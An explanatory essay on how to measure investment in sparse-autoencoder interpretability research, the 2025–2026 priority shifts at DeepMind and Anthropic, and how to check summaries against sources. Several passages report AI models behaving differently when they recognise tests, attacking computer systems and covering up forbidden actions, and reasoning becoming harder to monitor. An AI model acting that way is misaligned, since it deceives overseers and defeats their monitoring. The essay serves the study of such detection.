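Goodfire, the best-known company built around interpretability, announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025 and a $150 million round in February 2026 that valued it at $1.25 billion. Only the $50 million and the $150 million are investment. The valuation is the price of a new share multiplied by the total number of shares. If it includes the new money, the investors paid $150 million for 12% of Goodfire, and the other $1.1 billion is the implied value of the remaining shares, not money spent on research.

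In November 2026, The Information reported a much larger number in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. According to the article, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times about a possible acquisition or partnership, as OpenAI's staff tried to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches during the summer. A price discussed in talks is weaker evidence than a completed funding round, since no money has to change hands.

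These sums also don't measure investment in SAEs alone. Goodfire's investors have funded both the SAEs it released for open models in early 2025 and the work of Cammarata and his colleagues there, who now argue for studying neurons directly, without SAEs.

Buyers may care little about which method a company uses. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, lists Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations chosen to evaluate OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. A company that can sell that service has some value to a buyer whether its staff use SAEs, neurons or linear probes. A high price may also partly reflect how few people have the relevant experience.

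### Staff

Headcounts come closer to measuring research effort, but the usual figures are vague. Introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, the podcast host Robert Wiblin says mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. He doesn't explain how they were counted. The total would depend heavily on whether it includes students, people who work on interpretability part of the time, and academics who study neural networks without any interest in safety.

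In 2025, Stephen McAleese published estimates of the number of full-time staff at each of the organisations he listed as working on AI safety. They add up to about 600 people in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy. If "hundreds" of people work on mechanistic interpretability, they would make up a large part of the 600, unless many of them are students or academics outside those organisations. The two figures probably cover different groups of people, so dividing one by the other would not give a meaningful share.

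Headcounts are also slow to reflect quick changes in methods. DeepMind's March 2025 post on the weaknesses of SAEs and its December post on the pragmatic programme each list eight people, six of whom appear on both. A count of interpretability researchers would have barely changed between the two dates, although the team had moved most of its effort to other subjects.

Individual researchers move between methods too. Subhash Kantamneni, who led the comparison of SAE probes with simpler classifiers on 113 tasks, is also a lead author on the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that introduced natural language autoencoders. A count of interpretability researchers would include him whichever of the two he was working on. To measure SAE research specifically, a survey would have to ask researchers how they had divided their time over a fixed period, and ask again a year later.

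### Computing power

Computing power is the only measure of investment that can apply to SAEs alone, because each SAE requires its own training run. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on a single A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs $24. This low cost helps explain why university groups can train dozens of SAEs for one paper.

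Company releases are much larger. OpenAI trained its GPT-4 SAE on 40 billion tokens, or 80 times as many. It has 16 million latents, compared with 73,728 in Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, or about 217 times as many. The work of training an SAE grows roughly in proportion to both, so the GPT-4 run needed something like

80 × 217 ≈ 17,000

times as much arithmetic. This is only a rough guide. GPT-4's activations are probably longer lists of numbers, which would raise the figure, while OpenAI's code saved work by skipping inactive latents.

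DeepMind reported that Gemma Scope, its 2024 collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 models, used more than 20% of the computation that had trained GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so 20% is about 6.3 × 10²². An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in 12 hours, so Gemma Scope used as much computation as nearly 12,000 runs of that length on a single A100.

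At the same $24 each, that comes to about $280,000, which is probably less than the staff cost. This figure excludes storage and the cost of running language models to describe the latents. DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations to disk, which would cost about $450,000 a month to keep at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month.

High computing costs don't necessarily mean high-quality research. Ghosh and colleagues cut the training data by 99% and saw little change in most benchmark scores, although the latents changed considerably. Smith and colleagues suggested looking for much cheaper ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality. If such ways were found, spending on computation could fall even as more people used SAEs.

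### Papers

Publication counts are easy to produce, and easy to repeat if the researcher states the search terms, but they depend heavily on which terms are chosen. A search for "interpretability" alone also returns work on medical models, credit scoring and many other subjects unrelated to SAEs. Searching titles for "sparse autoencoder" misses both *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the two papers that did most to popularise the method.

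Both of those appeared on Anthropic's own website, so a search limited to journals, conferences or preprint servers would miss them whatever search terms it used. It would also miss DeepMind's negative results from March 2025, which Smith and colleagues published as a collection of research snippets that they didn't consider suitable for a paper. Those results have influenced the debate about SAEs more than most papers have.

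Counting a laboratory's own posts has similar problems. Anthropic's *Research* page lists 232 posts across seven teams, including 35 (about 15%) for interpretability and 50 for alignment. These counts are weak evidence of interpretability's share of the company's research effort, because a post may represent anything from a week's work to a year's. The counts also depend on where a project is published. Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons is interpretability research, but it appeared on Anthropic's alignment blog.

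A count of papers gives equal weight to those that develop SAEs and those that criticize them. Many SAE papers from 2025 and 2026 test the method's limits, so the count could rise even as confidence in the method falls. The count is still a reasonable measure of how much attention researchers pay to SAEs, but it doesn't measure approval or funding.

### DeepMind's change of priority

A laboratory's stated priorities can be more specific than any of these numbers. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and would keep SAEs as one tool among several. They said their own disappointing probing results alone would not have caused the change. They also considered other groups' negative results on unlearning and steering, and the small number of cases in which SAEs had beaten a simpler method on a realistic task.

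They did not advise everyone to stop SAE research, but they thought researchers should spend less time improving the balance between sparsity and reconstruction and more time finding out what limits the method's usefulness. They pointed to Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example of a small change that reduced a known fault, and said they might return to the subject if someone made progress on the core problems.

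Nanda and colleagues gave a fuller explanation in December. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged their progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. They now consider this a tactical mistake, because nobody knew how low the error had to be or what a lower error would allow people to do. They recommend choosing a proxy task, a test on current models that should show whether the research is getting closer to its real goal.

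The main example comes from Anthropic, whose existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the model had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering direction for this awareness from its activations, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. SAE directions did no better at this task than ordinary steering directions, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

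The team concluded, as Peng and colleagues did in a 2025 position paper, that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to studying known ones. They stopped prioritizing SAE research because it "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment". They also give crowding as a reason to avoid an area, and say a researcher can much more easily have a large impact on the interpretability of reasoning models than on SAEs.

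Later that month, DeepMind nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models. DeepMind reported storing about 110 petabytes of data to produce it, roughly five times as much as for the original Gemma Scope, and training more than a trillion parameters in total. By data and parameters, this was the company's largest investment in such tools, and it came nine months after its researchers had made the subject a lower priority. A team can stop trying to improve a method and still supply it to others. But someone who tracked only computing power would have reached the opposite conclusion about investment in 2025 from someone who tracked only announcements.

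### Anthropic's change of priority

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced a similar shift for different reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing what models do at other levels of detail.

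Lindsey's first reason is that reading what models write may become a less effective way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitoring activations directly is therefore more urgent. The second reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were responding to when they did so.

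These reasons concern the demand for interpretability more than the performance of any one method. Anthropic also continued SAE research during the year in question. In June 2026, its *Circuits Updates* (2026) included preliminary work by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson on "turn-averaged" SAEs, which the introduction presents as building on a valuable tool. Anthropic asks readers to treat the update's contents like early results that a colleague might share at a lab meeting, so the work is evidence of continued interest but not of a large programme.

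### What a change of priority is evidence of

A team deciding what to work on next compares the likely benefit of one more project with the alternatives. It may pass over a valid method because the method is expensive, many other people are already working on it, or something more urgent has come up. It may also choose a doubtful method if success would be valuable enough. The decision is therefore evidence about whether latents correspond to features in the studied model only through the team's reasons for it.

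DeepMind's reasons include evidence about SAEs, most of which was already public. Engels and Nanda also worked on the 113-task comparison with Kantamneni, and Nanda and five others who signed the December post also signed the March post that reported DeepMind's own probing study. Treating the two studies, the March decision and the December programme as four independent pieces of evidence against SAEs would therefore count much of the same evidence twice. The decision does add the judgement of people who had used the method for more than a year, including on projects that they may never have published. That judgement deserves some weight, especially since they had good reason to hope for a different result.

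Anthropic's decision is weaker evidence against the method, because researchers could have left a project that was going well to do urgent safety work. It is still some evidence, because the team would have had less reason to look for other approaches if breaking models into components had been close to giving investigators what they needed.

Critics of the pragmatic programme question its standard of success. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability research has to do the extra work of looking inside a model and still compete with methods that don't, so the projects that survive are those that improve a metric rather than produce understanding. A commenter on DeepMind's December post objected more broadly that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would prove useful, and that demanding a route to impact within ten years would have steered them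 away from it.

Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research sometimes produces the most important results, and they think part of the field should pursue it. But they expect too many researchers to choose it because it is enjoyable, and they say members of their team disagree about the right balance. They also accept understanding as a proxy task, for example when investigators try to find an objective that someone else has hidden in a model. SAEs have had some of their better results on such tasks, and the team says it is still excited about SAE research on them.

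## Checking a summary against its source

Most people learn about SAE research and its funding from news articles, wikis and digests written by language models. A summary can contain real numbers and still be wrong about what they measure, as the following four examples show.

### Unstable features described as noise

According to the abstract of the paper by Gerasimov and colleagues, unstable latents, the ones that rarely reappear in another run, are "not merely failed or noisy latents". But a machine-written summary of the paper describes them as noise artefacts.

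Unstable latents from different runs occupy similar regions of activation space, which noise would not do. Calling them noise is an understandable mistake, because removing one has little effect on the model's predictions. But someone who trusted the digest might delete these latents, or ignore what they respond to, and lose information that every run had found in some form.

A summary would also go too far if it said that unstable latents are always real structure divided up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that their evidence doesn't prove this for every unstable latent. They also write that their pooled dictionary kept its explained variance "in this setting", and they don't claim that a single training run could do the same. A summary that left out "in this setting" would suggest that stability can always be achieved without a tradeoff.

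### A success rate with no source

The *Mechanistic Interpretability* page of Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI safety, was last edited in January 2026. Its source file has a summary in a field called "llmSummary", which suggests a language model wrote it. According to the summary, researchers have extracted more than 34 million interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet and achieved "75-85% success in causal validation". A reader would naturally conclude that about four in five of those features had passed a causal test.

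The same range appears in two other places on the page, where it refers to something else:

| Where it appears | What the 75–85% refers to |
|---|---|
| Summary | Causal validation, with no method named |
| Table of techniques | Causal validation by activation patching |
| Notes below the table | "Well-designed experiments" in which patching identified causal circuits |

So the figure isn't about SAEs. The table lists them in a separate row, which gives their success rate as "70-90% interpretable features".

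The range can't be traced past the notes, which give no link and name no study, and the page has no footnotes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* can't be the source of a rate for Claude's latents, because Templeton and colleagues steered with latents they had selected rather than a random sample. The range could be somebody's rough estimate or a language model's invention.

Even with a source, the summary would need to define "well-designed." Suppose researchers run 100 patching experiments and 60 succeed. If they later exclude 20 of the failures as badly designed, the success rate rises from 60% to 75%.

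The 34 million in the summary is the size of the largest dictionary. About 65% of its latents were dead, which leaves about 12 million, and nobody has checked that each of those has a clear meaning.

The summary also cites a "25-39% hint rate" as a sign of promise for detecting deception, but the same figure appears as a disappointing result in a list of key points on the same page. According to a table further down, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints only 25% of the time, so the figure is how often models acknowledged a hint in their written reasoning, not a success rate for interpretability.

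A summary may also link to a source that doesn't support its claim. Longterm Wiki cites a paper from April 2024 for its statement that DeepMind deprioritised SAEs, but DeepMind announced that decision in March 2025.

### Totals for investment and staff

The same page gives three ranges for annual global investment in interpretability: $75–150 million in the summary, $50–100 million in an assessment table, and $10–100 million in the overview. All three include $75–100 million, so they don't strictly contradict one another. But the low end of the summary's range is 7.5 times that of the overview's, and someone who saw only one range would not know how uncertain the estimate is.

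The evidence listed beside the middle range is Goodfire's $50 million funding round and the fact that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI have dedicated teams. Neither gives an annual total, because a funding round pays for several years of work and we can't infer a team's budget from its existence.

The wiki also publishes a total for interpretability grants, which is far larger than its total for mechanistic interpretability. Some difference is reasonable because interpretability is the wider category, but part of the larger total is misfiled, since it includes a study of cash transfers. Reading the list of recipients is the quickest way to find errors like this.

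The wiki labels its figure for the size of Anthropic's interpretability team as an estimate with no published source. The label is good practice, but it helps only if people who repeat the figure include the label.

### A paper that changed after publication

Sometimes a summary was accurate when someone wrote it. Korznikov and colleagues posted their comparison of SAEs with partly random controls on 17 February 2026 and revised it on 3 November. The abstract changed in two important ways:

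| | February | November |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features | SAEs recovered only 9% | Three of four designs recovered 7–9% |
| Conclusion | SAEs do not reliably break down a model's mechanisms | Current metrics can't certify that they do |

An article from March could quote the abstract word for word and still contain a claim that the researchers have since narrowed. The article wouldn't show the change, so a reader has to compare its date with the paper's revision history.

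Some parts of the revised paper are less cautious than others. According to the conclusion, the controls "match fully-trained SAEs" on every kind of test, including reconstruction, but in an appendix, the trained SAEs are significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons. The appendix also describes "roughly a quarter" of the probing and editing comparisons as not significant, but the correct figure from its own counts is 19 out of 60, nearly a third.

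Those counts combine controls that performed very differently. The next table separates them and shows how often the trained SAE was significantly better.

| Control | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-frozen decoder | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Frozen decoder or frozen encoder | 19 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

A writer could truthfully report either that trained SAEs beat the controls in 41 of 60 comparisons or that they beat the closest control in only 2 of 12. Anyone reporting the second result should add that the closest control is only partly random and that each SAE had only three training runs.

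### A checking procedure

These cases suggest six checks, roughly in order of how quickly they can expose a problem.

1. **Find the primary page and its latest version.** Search the paper for the number or phrase in the summary, and read the sentences around it. If the number appears only in other summaries, treat it as unsourced, however many of them repeat it.

2. **Identify the model, the layer and the dictionary.** The dictionary's size, design and L0 all matter. The share of unstable latents, for example, varies so much between models and layers that "SAE features are unstable" is too vague to be true or false.

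3. **Ask which of the seven questions the study tested.** They are fit, description, comparison with chance, reproducibility, unity, causal role and usefulness. Summaries often treat a good result on one as a good result on another. A claim that researchers "found" a feature may rest only on a description that matched some texts.

4. **Look for the control and the baseline.** OpenAI used a control in a study of a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers compared 148 pairs of good and bad responses and picked the 100 latents whose estimated effects differed most between them. They then steered with each latent and plotted its effect against the typical range for random latents. Without that range, a reader couldn't tell whether a change in behaviour was unusual.

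5. **Check the denominator, the number of seeds and the choice of examples.** mohamed_bal (2026), in *I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders*, gives a striking figure in the headline, that 77% of "recovered" features were causally inert. This is 17 of 22 features in a toy SAE that was weak by design. In the best SAE tested, the figure was 2 of 22, or 9%. The post opens by stating that the result is not a claim about production SAEs, but people who share the headline may not include that.

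6. **Look for replies.** Comments, later papers and reviews may dispute the data or only the interpretation, and it is worth noting which. Sam Marks accepted DeepMind's probing results, for example, but denied that they were a good test of SAEs.

A reader short of time should start with the primary page and the denominator, which were enough to expose most of the errors above.

### "Researchers find the deception feature"

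Suppose a news article reports that scientists have found the part of an AI model that lights up when the model lies, and that it is 85% accurate. The article and the study behind it are invented, but the details resemble those of real work.

The primary source is a paper about "a latent associated with instructed lying", a weaker claim than the article's headline. A second version of the paper, posted a month after the article, adds that the latent also activates on stories about fraud.

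The researchers studied one open model with 9 billion parameters. They used a single SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on one middle layer. The paper contains no evidence about other models, including the commercial chatbot pictured in the article.

The researchers asked the model 40 questions, telling it to lie on 20 of them, and looked for the latent that best separated the lies from the honest answers. They also used that latent to steer the model. The study therefore gives evidence about the latent's description and causal role, but not about the other five questions. The evidence about description is ambiguous, because the latent might respond to the instruction to lie rather than to lying itself. Testing it on lies that nobody requested, and on honest mistakes, would help show what it responds to.

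The 85% means that the latent classified 34 of the 40 answers correctly. This would be impressive for a latent chosen in advance, but it was the best of 65,536. Imagine that every latent was useless and fired on each answer with a probability of one half. The chance that any particular latent gets at least 34 right is

[C(40,34) + C(40,35) + … + C(40,40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0000042

where C(40,k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of 40. Multiplying by 65,536 gives an expected 0.27 latents that do this well by luck, or about a 24% chance of at least one. Real latents fire less often and are not independent of one another, so this is only a rough guide. The remedy is to test the chosen latent on new answers. Suppose the researchers did this and it got 30 of 40 right. It would still be far better than guessing, but its accuracy would be 75%.

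That score also needs a baseline, such as the score of a linear probe trained on the original 40 answers. If the probe got 36 of the new answers right, anyone who wanted a lie detector should use the probe.

The steering result needs a control that steers with random latents at the same strength. At eight times the latent's maximum activation, the model gave false answers to 12 of 20 questions, compared with one of 20 without steering. If random latents led to seven false answers, much of the effect could come from disrupting the model. A disrupted model makes mistakes, so a false answer isn't necessarily a lie. A better test would check whether the model could still answer correctly when it had no reason to deceive.

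The researchers trained the SAE once, so nobody knows whether another seed would produce the same latent. There is also little reason to expect only one such latent. In a real comparison of 3,573 pairs of responses, one hiding a model's objective and the other admitting it, *43 sae features differentiate concealment from confession* reports 43 latents that distinguish the two. Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary likewise had separate latents for several kinds of deception.

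The article prints the three texts that activated the latent most strongly, and all three are clearly lies. A random sample from the latent's full range of activations would be more informative, particularly if it included the fraud stories.

A commenter on the paper reports that the latent also fires when the model plays a villain in a game. The researchers reply that this is still a form of deception. They may be right, but a company using the latent to monitor its chatbot could get alarms when customers ask for crime stories.

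A more accurate headline would be "One unit in one AI model can often tell requested lies from honest answers, but a simpler method does better".
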